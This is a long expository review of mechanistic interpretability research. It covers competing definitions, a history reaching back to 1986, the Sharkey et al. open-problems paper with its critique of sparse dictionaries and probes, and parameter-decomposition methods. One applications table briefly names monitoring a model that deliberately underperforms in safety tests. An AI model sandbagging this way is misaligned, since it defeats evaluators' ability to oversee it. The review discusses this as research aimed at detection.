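How much each criterion matters depends on the goal. To explain a behaviour without a prior hypothesis, Mueller and colleagues suggest starting with directions learned by an unsupervised method, and they add human understandability as a fifth criterion. To verify a hypothesis, they suggest using distributed alignment search and measuring faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy. To locate or edit a behaviour, searching over layers, heads or neurons may be enough, and the final test is how well the edited model performs.

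Researchers often measure faithfulness but measure the other criteria less consistently. Testing generality requires carefully chosen examples unlike those used in the search, and researchers usually assume selectivity without testing it. Nobody has a reliable measure of understandability. Faithfulness itself has had two meanings. In the 2024 version, Mueller and colleagues pointed out that some researchers want a circuit to reproduce everything the model does, including its mistakes, while others want only the parts that help with the task. The heads in the IOI circuit that lower the logit of the right answer belong only in the first kind of circuit.

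They also call for research on non-linear mediators. Their 2024 example was the circle of weekdays, which is non-linear only in a loose sense. The published version gives a better example: features that a network encodes in the length of a vector, regardless of its direction. They suggest treating a region that spans several layers as one mediator, too. For example, a researcher could find all the components that matter for subject–verb agreement and intervene on them while the model answers questions. If the answers hardly change, the model may be relying on word associations instead of parsing the sentences.

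However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can match any neural network to any algorithm, so a perfect match reveals nothing about the network. Non-linear features may well exist, but researchers who look for them need an independent limit on the map's complexity, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set one.

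Mueller and colleagues also want standard benchmarks that compare different mediators on the same model and task. Several of them helped build one in 2025, though it measures only faithfulness and sparsity.

### A history from 1986 and a change of title

Mueller and colleagues start their history in 1986, long before *Zoom In*. That year, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation, the training method that made multi-layer networks popular. They inspected every weight and activation to see what their networks had learned, then compared the algorithm they found with how a person would solve the task. Mueller and colleagues say this was arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study.

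For the next two decades, researchers extracted rules or decision trees from small networks, often after pruning them. As networks grew, the rules became too numerous to read, and visualisation became more popular. After 2012, researchers increasingly shared large pretrained models and studied them with fast correlational methods, including maps of which inputs mattered and, later, probes. Around 2017, some began to change individual neurons and observe the effects. In 2020, Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models by measuring the indirect effect of individual neurons and attention heads on gender bias.

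The label "mechanistic" for the 1986 paper is retrospective, and reading every weight of a tiny network is much easier than explaining a language model. But the longer history shows that as networks outgrew the existing methods, researchers often turned to faster ones that gave weaker evidence about causes, and then had to find ways to test causes again.

The subtitle of the 2024 version included the phrase "Causal Interpretability". A later version changed this to "Mechanistic Interpretability", and the published title adds "for NLP". Mueller and colleagues say they focus on language models because of their own expertise, the importance of MI in NLP and the need to keep the survey manageable. They give no reason for replacing "causal" with "mechanistic".

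A footnote in the published version does distinguish the two terms. Research is mechanistic if it tries to understand a model through its components or internal representations, and causal if it intervenes on the inputs or the representations. Training an SAE is therefore only mechanistic, and changing words in a prompt to explain a prediction is only causal. The new title fits better by these definitions, because the survey covers probes and SAEs and leaves out most research that intervenes only on inputs. However, Mueller and colleagues also describe MI as "equivalent to extracting causal graphs", which would exclude an SAE study that never intervenes. They cover research that fits the footnote's broader definition, but they think it should achieve the extraction of causal graphs.

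## Saphra and Wiegreffe: four meanings of "mechanistic"

Many researchers besides Mueller and colleagues were calling their work mechanistic by 2024, and they meant different things by the word. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) sorted these uses into four definitions, two based on what the research does and two on who does it. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published interpretability research in natural language processing (NLP) since 2019, so they write from one side of the divide they describe.

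### The four definitions

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that turn its input into its output.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or activations.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the MI community.
- **Broad cultural:** any research on the interpretability of AI, especially of language models.

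A causal mechanism is a function by which some variables determine others. Under the narrow technical definition, a study has to find such a function among the network's internal representations, but it doesn't have to explain the whole path from input to output. Some researchers, including Geiger and Mueller, think it should. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this stricter requirement would exclude induction heads, because a full account would also have to explain how the model recognises that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it.

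To decide who belongs to the community under the narrow cultural definition, Saphra and Wiegreffe look at a paper's lead authors. They count a paper as MI if those authors entered the field through the MI or AI alignment community, and as NLP if those authors have close ties to the interpretability researchers around the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

Four examples show how much the definitions differ. Suppose one team trains a probe to read from a model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A second team trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same activations and labels its features, without intervening on any of them. A third runs a behavioural study, giving the model sentences and checking whether it chooses the right verb. The fourth example is Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads.

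| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | No | Yes | Depends on the authors | Yes |
| SAE without interventions | No | Yes | Depends on the authors, but usually yes | Yes |
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Behavioural test | No | No | Depends on the authors, but usually no | Yes |

The probe and the SAE fail the narrow technical definition because neither team has shown that the model uses what it found. The behavioural test can show that changing a word changes the verb, but it doesn't examine the model's internals. Even the induction-head study meets the definition only in part, because its evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

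The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas wrote on social media that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to be mainly "the authors' social network". In his glossary, Nanda counted activation patching as MI and credited it to ROME, a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, but oddly classed ROME itself as not MI.

### How the term moved from images to language

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the series of articles that began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*. At the time, interpretability in machine learning mostly meant saliency maps, which use gradients to highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. Several studies had already cast doubt on them. Olah later recalled that, shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit"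 because of these maps. He wanted a name that would persuade people like this colleague to reconsider his work on circuits.

The name marked a real difference in computer vision but not in language research, which few people in machine learning were following. Saphra analysed the papers at ICML 2020 and found that more than three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

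In 2021 Olah and several colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. NLP researchers had been studying the internals of these models since about 2016 and had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. ACL's main conference had included an interpretability track since 2020. These researchers sometimes used saliency maps but relied mainly on probes and on analysis of attention patterns, the geometry of representations and single neurons. The contrast with saliency maps therefore did little to distinguish MI from their work. MI researchers later dropped the contrast themselves when they adopted gradient methods such as attribution patching.

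According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers differed from NLP researchers more in culture than in method. Many came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, because they believed language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, in case the findings helped others build more capable AI. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed, and MI researchers may have taken their absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

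### Methods and debates that came round again

Saphra and Wiegreffe give many examples of MI researchers revisiting things NLP researchers had already tried. One of the clearest is activation patching, which Vig and colleagues and, separately, Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2020, two years before the ROME paper that Nanda credited.

Another example is sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs. In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues published SPINE, a method for making word embeddings sparse and easier to interpret. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used SAEs to split a language model's activations into interpretable features, and many more SAE papers followed. This pair is weaker evidence of repetition than the first because SPINE, though a precedent for the method, dealt with word embeddings and so could not have shown what a transformer represents in its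 later layers.

The same debates also recurred. In the late 2010s, NLP researchers found that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and simpler probes, and some began to intervene on the model to check whether it used the information the probe extracted. Critics of SAEs now ask for the same kind of check. Both communities have also faced the objection that nobody can explain a large model one neuron at a time.

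These examples show that MI researchers repeated earlier work, but not how often, because Saphra and Wiegreffe did not count the MI papers that overlooked relevant research. Much of their evidence of friction consists of social media posts by annoyed NLP researchers. They plausibly attribute the oversights to popular guides to MI, which often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who followed one would have missed most of the earlier work.

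### Why NLP researchers adopted the label

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The pizza is a joke about student societies that discuss MI and existential risk over meals. Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in MI grants. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, reported that people about to start a PhD overwhelmingly named MI when he asked what excited them most. Researchers also used the label to show that they were following the MI discussion and wanted to join it.

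Saphra and Wiegreffe didn't survey the people who adopted the label, and some may simply have thought it described their work. Many NLP studies that intervened on neurons or attention heads had met the narrow technical definition all along. But the incentives would explain why the label also spread to work that didn't meet that definition.

The two communities share a name but have not merged. NLP researchers make more use of linguistics and formal language theory, while MI researchers are more interested in circuits and in how abilities form during training. In November 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe still found that MI researchers rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations.

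### What MI researchers could say in reply

An MI researcher could accept this history and still argue that the earlier work had the tools but did not aim to explain the model's whole computation. A probe might locate the information that a subject is plural, but reverse engineering also requires an account of how the model computes that information and uses it to choose a verb. Bereska and Gavves treat the ambition to explain the whole computation as a defining feature of the field. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Olah was among the first to attempt a truly systematic programme to open the black box and understand all its pieces.

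MI researchers could also point to their standards. Wang and colleagues, who found the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2, wrote that MI should "discover, understand, and verify" the algorithms in a model's weights. They tested the circuit for faithfulness, minimality and completeness, and reported where it did not fully meet these criteria.

The circuits are the best evidence that mechanistic interpretability offered something new. NLP researchers had already described single attention heads that behave in predictable ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that Olsson and colleagues went further by explaining how pairs of heads work together, and that this excited NLP researchers too.

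This is a good defence of the work on circuits between 2020 and 2023, but it covers less of what people now call MI. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's MI team, which includes Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. The team reported that studying a model's internals had not proved inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. It also said that SAEs are not reverse engineering, because their errors are too large and they describe representations instead of mechanisms. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", the tool most associated with the older NLP work.

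Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that the alignment community might one day turn away from MI. DeepMind's team has moved away from its original aim, but it still studies internals and calls this work MI when the purpose is to understand or explain behaviour. The forum post *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?* tells newcomers that the older meaning is now called "ambitious mech interp". One commenter replied that it was "perverse" to use "mechanistic" for probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms.

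### A stricter definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, went in the opposite direction. They define MI by the kind of explanation it produces, which must meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** it explains the network itself, meaning why the network gives these probabilities to the next token. Reading the reasoning that a chatbot writes out before it answers doesn't count, because that text is produced by a larger system that also includes a sampling method and perhaps tools.
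- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" describes a cause but fails this condition, because there is no aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows the causes step by step from beginning to end, with no gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to real atoms but leaves out the steps. Correlations, general laws and statements of purpose fail too.
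- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

The model-level condition is partly historical. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that people could study whole systems in the same causal way, and that explaining a model may not explain a system in which it uses tools or works with other models. This is a considerable limit because people mostly use AI through such systems.

They also set a demanding standard called explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation to predict the model's activations at each layer as well as its output. In the month problems, for example, moving round a circle of months gives the same answers as adding ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds, so only an explanation that describes the addition could be explanatorily faithful.

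Several well-known results would not qualify as MI under this definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves assess the accounts of modular addition and circuit efficiency. The other assessments below follow from their conditions.

| Result | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition in a small network | Passes | The account matches the activations closely from layer to layer |
| Induction circuit in a two-layer model | Probably passes | The account runs from the earlier token to the raised logit |
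| Induction heads in large models | Fails | Most of the path is unexplained and the evidence is largely correlational |
| IOI circuit in GPT-2 | Fails on a strict reading | The account leaves out the feedforward blocks |
| "Mine" and "yours" directions in the Othello model | Fails | Editing shows that the model uses them, but not how it computes them |
| SAE features without interventions | Fails | A list of features is not a chain of causes |
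| Circuit efficiency | Fails | Efficiency is not an entity in the network |

The account of modular addition comes from a 2023 study by Nanda, Lawrence Chan and others. Their network represents numbers as rotations and adds them by combining the rotations. Saphra and Wiegreffe's objection has less force for the two-layer induction circuit than for large models, because Elhage and colleagues explained both how the previous token head makes the match possible and how the induction head's output raises the right logit.

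Circuit efficiency is a more doubtful case. Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to explain why some networks memorise their training data long before they learn a general rule. In their account, the circuit for the general rule is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits from weights of the same overall size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify this explanation as non-ontic, but researchers can measure both logits and weights. A better reason to exclude it might be that it explains why training favours one circuit over another, not how either circuit works.

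They don't apply the causal-mechanistic condition very strictly. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they rate SAEs as moderate on this condition and circuits as good, although the IOI circuit has obvious gaps. If they enforced the "no gaps" rule, little would qualify beyond work on small networks trained on simple tasks. They stress that not meeting the definition doesn't make research less valuable, and that concept-based methods could supply material for mechanistic explanations.

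The ontic condition is also hard to apply because it requires knowing whether an explanation is true. The companion paper describes two studies, one of them by Chughtai and colleagues, of networks that combine elements of mathematical groups. Each study gave a seemingly valid explanation of the same model, but the two mechanisms are incompatible, so at least one study must describe a process that does not take place in the network.

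Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that an explanation that keeps predicting the activations at every layer and the effects of interventions on them is unlikely to succeed by luck. When two explanations seem valid, they recommend the one that is simpler, harder to adjust after the fact and better at predicting data its authors had not seen.

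## Sharkey and colleagues: the open problems paper

Although researchers disagree about the meaning of "mechanistic", 29 of them published a joint paper in January 2025 on the unsolved problems of mechanistic interpretability (MI). The title page lists 19 institutions, counting King's College London and Imperial College London separately. In their online announcement, Sharkey and colleagues described the group as about 30 researchers from 18 organisations.

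Six of the 29 authors worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo combined everyone's views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation that paid for the work. Lee Sharkey managed the project, Bilal Chughtai did much of the final writing and editing, and all the authors helped with some of the sections. The January version includes a disclaimer that the views expressed are not necessarily those of any individual author or institution. The abstract of the September 2025 journal version omits it, but the paper is still a synthesis, so a claim in it is weak evidence of what any one author believes.

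### Mechanisms that generalise

Sharkey and colleagues define MI as work on "the mechanisms underlying neural network generalization". A network generalises when it does well on inputs it was not trained on, and they assume it does so by using the same internal computation for many inputs. The induction circuit is an example because it works for any pair of tokens. This is a technical definition in Saphra and Wiegreffe's scheme, though a loose one, since the open problems paper also covers probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

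Sharkey and colleagues say that people understand how a network makes decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three threads of interpretability research, which a bank's lending model can illustrate. Some researchers build models that are interpretable by design, such as a decision tree that the bank's staff can read. Others explain single decisions of large networks, such as why the model refused one applicant. MI researchers study how the network assesses applicants in general. Interest in this third thread grew as models such as GPT-3 began to generalise more widely.

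Bereska and Gavves treat concept-based interpretability as a separate paradigm, but Sharkey and colleagues include it in MI alongside reverse engineering, which starts from the network's parts. They think reverse engineering is necessary because networks may rely on things nobody would think to look for. Some image models, for instance, recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, which researchers looking only for fins and scales would miss.

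Reverse engineering has three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions.

### Decomposition and the case against sparse dictionaries

Neurons, attention heads and layers are the obvious parts to divide a network into, but neurons and heads often do several unrelated jobs, and some representations seem to span several layers. Methods such as principal component analysis instead find directions in the activations, but they can't find more directions than there are dimensions. They would therefore fail on a network that stores five features in two dimensions.

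Sparse dictionary learning (SDL) does not have this limit. The term covers SAEs, transcoders (which predict a later activation from an earlier one) and crosscoders (which can span many layers at once). Sharkey and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" because "feature" already has too many meanings. They describe SDL as the most popular family of unsupervised decomposition methods, then raise many objections to it.

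Several of these concern how well SDL works in practice. When researchers replace a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model performs worse. GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but in the extreme case they have one latent for every input and explain nothing. Adding the missing part back as an "error node" restores the model's accuracy, but that node contains everything the dictionary failed to explain. Much of the error follows a linear pattern, which suggests that the dictionaries miss something systematic. Training a dictionary also takes a lot of compute, since it typically has more parameters than the layer it is trained on.

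Other objections concern SDL's assumptions. A dictionary of directions could be complete only if the network represented all of its concepts linearly. This is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and some models are counterexamples to it. There is good evidence for the weak form, which holds that a network represents some concepts linearly.

SDL also assumes that sparser descriptions are easier to interpret. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and every dog input contains both. A dictionary with these two directions needs two active latents for a dog, with a total strength of 2. A second dictionary, which replaces "dog" with the sum of the two directions scaled to length 1, needs only one active latent, with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the second,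 whose "animal" latent no longer fires on dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption. In feature splitting, a related problem, a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones, perhaps one for each breed. Sharkey and colleagues suggest minimising the length of the whole description instead, but add that there may be no adequate proxy for interpretability.

A list of latents also leaves out how they are arranged. Separate latents for the seven weekdays would not reveal that the days lie on a circle. Researchers can add this information later if they need to know only how each feature relates to a few others, but the whole approach may not work if they need the relations between all features. It is also unclear how to apply SDL to representations spread over several attention heads, or how to turn representations spread over several layers into a causal account.

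The most fundamental objection is that sparse dictionary learning decomposes activations, while the network's mechanisms are in its weights and nonlinearities. In the induction circuit, a dictionary might contain a latent for "the previous token was D". The latent would show when this information is present, but not how the previous token head's weights put it there.

Finally, the latents may not include the concepts that people need. The model may not use the concept, the dictionary may be too small, or the SAE's training text may be too narrow. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them, which suggests that the training text was the cause in this case. This dependence on the text is a problem for a method that was supposed to find the network's own basic units, since those should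 not change with the text the researcher chose.

Better training might reduce the errors and the cost, but the objection about mechanisms would apply even to a perfect dictionary.

A lack of theory underlies these complaints. Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature. Superposition may be real or only a useful way of thinking, and researchers know less about how networks compute with superposed features than about how they store them. Sharkey and colleagues hope that theories of why networks generalise will suggest what the natural parts of a network are, but no such theory has yet produced objects that interpretability researchers can readily use. Researchers could also train networks to be easy to decompose from the start, but many attempts have made the networks perform worse, and superposition has returned in other parts of them.

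### Description and validation

Once researchers have identified a part of the network, they need a hypothesis about what activates it, what it does to the rest of the network, or both. The table lists the main methods and the improvements Sharkey and colleagues want.

| Method | Main shortcoming | Problem posed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate a part most | Annotators gave the same directions in BERT very different meanings when the example texts came from different datasets | Back up these correlations with causal evidence |
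| Attribution (scoring inputs or earlier parts) | Gradients are only a first approximation, and some methods give the same result whatever the model has learned | Find efficient methods that are also accurate |
| Logit lens | It measures only a part's direct effect on the output | Extend it to effects on later parts of the network |
| Causal interventions | Each takes a run of the model, which is too expensive for very large numbers of latents | Establish whether fast approximations are good enough |
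| Reading the model's written reasoning | The text does not fully reflect how the model reached its answer | Use model internals in training or monitoring to make the text more faithful |

The first method is especially easy to trust too much, because researchers have found plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

Sharkey and colleagues repeat Räuker and colleagues' complaint that researchers often treat descriptions as conclusions when they are hypotheses. They suggest several tests. A good description should predict when a part will activate and what removing it will do. It might also explain the model's mistakes, or help a researcher write an input that causes one. Researchers can replace a part with a handmade version, as Cammarata and colleagues did with a curve detector in 2020, or try their methods on networks built by hand to follow a known algorithm. The most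 demanding test is to use the description on a practical task that wasn't chosen for being easy, and do as well as the best method that needs no interpretation.

Two of the paper's open problems concern shared resources. Biologists learn a great deal from a few heavily studied species, such as the fruit fly, but mechanistic interpretability has no agreed equivalent. The ideal network would be open, take little compute to run and be representative of other networks, with public training data and several copies trained from different random starting weights. GPT-2 and the small networks that do modular addition each meet only some of these conditions. The field also needs benchmarks with known answers. One way to make them is to compile a simple program into a network's weights, but a method that succeeds on such a network may still fail on one that learned its algorithm in training.

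In the journal version, Sharkey and colleagues admit that complete reverse engineering might never succeed. Even if researchers find the natural parts of a large network, there may be too many of them, or they may be too complicated to use.

### Why a good probe can mislead

Concept-based researchers avoid the decomposition problem by choosing the concept themselves. Their main tool is the probe, and Sharkey and colleagues see two main difficulties with it.

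To train a probe, someone has to define the concept precisely enough to label examples of it, so a probe cannot reveal a concept that nobody had thought of. The examples may also differ in ways unrelated to the concept. A probe for dishonesty trained on false statements about geography and true statements about cooking may learn to tell geography from cooking. Contrast-consistent search needs fewer labels, because it looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, but researchers still have to write the pairs.

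The other difficulty is that probes detect correlation, so they can pick up information that the network never uses. Activations also have so many dimensions that chance patterns are easy to find. In 768 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always fit 700 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing on new examples exposes a probe that has fitted only chance patterns, but the dishonesty probe will still pass if the new examples are also about geography and cooking. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want test data that differ from the training data in ways that matter for the task.

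Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening. Methods such as distributed alignment search build the intervention into the search, but they need more specialised data. As an exception, a probe that detects only a correlate may be acceptable if the correlation also holds on the inputs where people will use the probe. A probe that raises an alarm could meet this condition, though that would be hard to confirm for situations nobody has seen yet.

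### What is wrong with the circuit pipeline

Sharkey and colleagues use circuit discovery, the procedure that produced the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, as a case study. They point out that researchers usually revise their account of the components several times but publish only the final version.

The procedure starts with a task that people have defined, so it has some of the same problems as probing, even though it looks like reverse engineering. One problem is that a circuit can match the full model on average without matching it on individual inputs. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit has 6 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 3, but the circuit is wrong on both prompts. Joseph Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that circuits' performance varies widely across inputs within a task, and that faithfulness scores depend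 on how researchers carry out the intervention.

Another weakness is that the graph's nodes are usually attention heads and feedforward blocks, or else SAE latents, and none of these is a satisfactory way to divide the model into parts. A search for components that help with the task can also miss backup components and components that push the model away from the right answer. Sharkey and colleagues suggest learning the tasks from the model instead of choosing them, and learning the decomposition and the circuits together.

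The journal version introduces the term "streetlight interpretability" for research on models or behaviours that seem easier than average to interpret. The name comes from the story of a person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Researchers deliberately chose simple tasks for most circuit studies, so the success of these studies is little evidence of how hard an arbitrary task would be. Language models already write and test descriptions of latents, and Sharkey and colleagues want to automate more of interpretability research. But they think that automating the whole current pipeline would not produce satisfactory explanations.

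### Applications and the progress they need

Some goals need much more progress than others. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish progress in decomposing networks from progress in describing the parts. They also ask how much of a network a project must cover and how causal its descriptions must be. These distinctions suggest roughly the following requirements for their main goals.

| Goal | Example | Progress needed |
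|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detecting that a model is deliberately doing badly in a safety test | Descriptions of a few important concepts, which must be reliable on unfamiliar inputs |
| Control | Removing knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon | Causal descriptions, and parts specific enough to change without side effects |
| Prediction | Forecasting behaviour in new situations, or abilities that will appear later in training | Wide coverage of the network, deep descriptions, and an account of how mechanisms form |
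| Extracting knowledge | Learning biology from a model that predicts protein structures | Parts found without relying on human concepts, and descriptions that people can learn from |

Monitoring is therefore probably the goal closest to being met, and prediction the furthest. Knowledge extraction has at least one precedent, which Sharkey and colleagues cite. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

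All four could be useful for policy. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and interpretability tools might help with both. They might also help companies explain automated decisions, as European data protection law can require, or find copyrighted works that a model has memorised. More speculatively, governments might use them to check compliance with a treaty on AI. But companies rarely explain in their safety plans how they would use such tools. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, committed the company to reducing biological risks without giving specific measures.

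Some of the open problems are philosophical, such as what interpretability is for and how to measure its success. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretation is only one possible way to make systems fair or safe, so people who want such systems should not assume they need it. Sharkey and colleagues accept that researchers should compare interpretability tools with methods that involve no interpretation, but they argue that a tool that does slightly worse may still be worth developing, because it can add something to the stronger method or overtake it later. This is reasonable for a young field, but they don't say how long a tool may lag before that counts against it.

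They also worry about misuse of the field's results. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the UK House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues call this false and write that interpretability research has so far produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer in the real world.

### A list without a ranking

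Sharkey and colleagues say that they discuss which directions the field might benefit from most, but they don't rank the problems or estimate the resources needed to solve them. Their priorities show mainly in what they emphasize. They call decomposition a central problem, give it more space than description or validation, and introduce it as perhaps the most important flaw in circuit discovery. In the journal version, they also urge the field to try very different approaches, such as decomposing the weights. A funder could reasonably conclude that decomposition comes first, but would get little help choosing between a new benchmark and a new theory of features.

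The paper is also imprecise in places where a single author might have had to take a position. It calls SDL's errors too high without saying what error would be low enough. It presents feature splitting as a failure of sparsity, then notes in brackets that people debate whether splitting is a problem at all. It cites a claim that distributed alignment search can produce illusions and a rebuttal, but does not judge between them. It recommends that researchers pursue both scientific and engineering goals, and a phrase added to the conclusion of the journal version leaves open whether the field's ambitious goals can be achieved at all. The number of authors only partly explains this imprecision, since the field had no agreed measures to cite. Broad authorship also has an advantage, because criticism of SDL is more convincing when people who helped develop it sign it.

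### Progress on four of the problems

Since January 2025, researchers have made measurable progress on four of these problems: decomposing weights instead of activations, avoiding feature splitting, explaining attention that is spread over several heads, and testing methods against fair standards. Some of the people who wrote the paper did much of this work.

#### From activations to weights

In the same month as the open problems paper, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that splits all of a network's weights into components. The components add up to the original weights, and as few of them as possible should be needed for any one input. Singular value decomposition, an older technique, also splits a weight matrix into parts, but it cannot separate mechanisms in superposition and is limited to single layers. The new method took a lot of compute because every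 component was as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the aim but, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, its method works with much smaller pieces and learns which of them matter for each input.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a complete, though small, language model. They write each weight matrix as a sum:

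$$W_l \approx \sum_c U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top$$

Each term, or subcomponent, reads one direction $V_c^l$ of the incoming activation and writes in one direction $U_c^l$. For every token, a second network gives each subcomponent an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a number between its $g$ and 1 and require the output to stay nearly the same. An important subcomponent therefore stays on, while an unimportant one may be anywhere from off to fully on. The researchers choose some of these multipliers at random and others with an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination.

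Testing many combinations of removals is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts together. If one subcomponent adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so the weaker test would miss them. Removing only one shifts the logit by 2, so a method that tests many combinations has to count both as important.

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. With the unimportant ones removed, it predicted text about as well as it had after 8–12% of its training compute. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 with an SAE was 10%, but that SAE replaced only one layer of a much larger model.

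After 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can therefore ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an adversary can exploit random noise in unused parts, so complete robustness may be the wrong aim, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They also concede that their graphs show which subcomponents influence which others, but not the function that connects them. The objection that SDL does not describe mechanisms has therefore been only partly answered.

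#### Feature splitting

The same training rule discourages splitting. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional signal, which takes two subcomponents, one for each axis. A split version might have three narrow subcomponents, aligned at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and mark only the best match as important. For the input (1, 0), the 0-degree subcomponent alone gives the right output, (1, 0). If the test leaves the 60-degree one on as well, the output becomes (1.25, 0.43), which is too long and points in the wrong direction, so training penalises the split version.

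Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by varying the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. When they enlarged transcoder dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion. This is good evidence that splitting comes from the method rather than the network, at least in small models.

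#### Attention across several heads

A head's attention scores depend on the product of its query and key matrices. Splitting both into subcomponents splits the product into pairs:

$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\left((U_{Q,c}^h)^\top U_{K,c'}^h\right)V_{K,c'}^\top$$

$Q$ and $K$ mark query and key subcomponents, and $h$ is the head. The formula leaves out the model's rotation of queries and keys according to their positions. Each query-key pair can contribute to several heads, and researchers can remove its contribution from all of them at once.

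Bushnaq and colleagues used this to study attention to the previous token, the first step of the induction circuit. One head in their model looked like an ordinary previous token head, but others in the same layer also attended to recent tokens. A single pair of subcomponents, active on almost every token, contributed to this behaviour in several heads. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed the attention to recent tokens in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong. A circuit study that used heads as nodes would have divided one mechanism into several. Bushnaq and colleagues' detailed evidence covers three attention behaviours, mainly in one layer.

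#### Fairer tests

*MIB*, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, proposes a shared benchmark for validation, with four tasks and five models, so that researchers can compare new methods on the same problems. It has one track for finding causal pathways and another for finding causal variables. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses building an AI agent to judge interpretability studies. Nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an agent, and human reviewers already disagree about whether a finding generalises.

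Bushnaq and colleagues also tried the most demanding test in the open problems paper, comparison with a strong competing method on a practical task. They found a subcomponent that helps the model complete emoticons and changed its output direction by hand, so that the model would write "o" after an opening such as a colon. They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. When trained on 947 examples, LoRA produced the same change with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the model's behaviour more. The manual edit needed no training examples for the new behaviour, which could be useful when labelled data are scarce. But the researchers chose emoticons because only a few subcomponents seemed to deal with them, so this was streetlight interpretability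 too.

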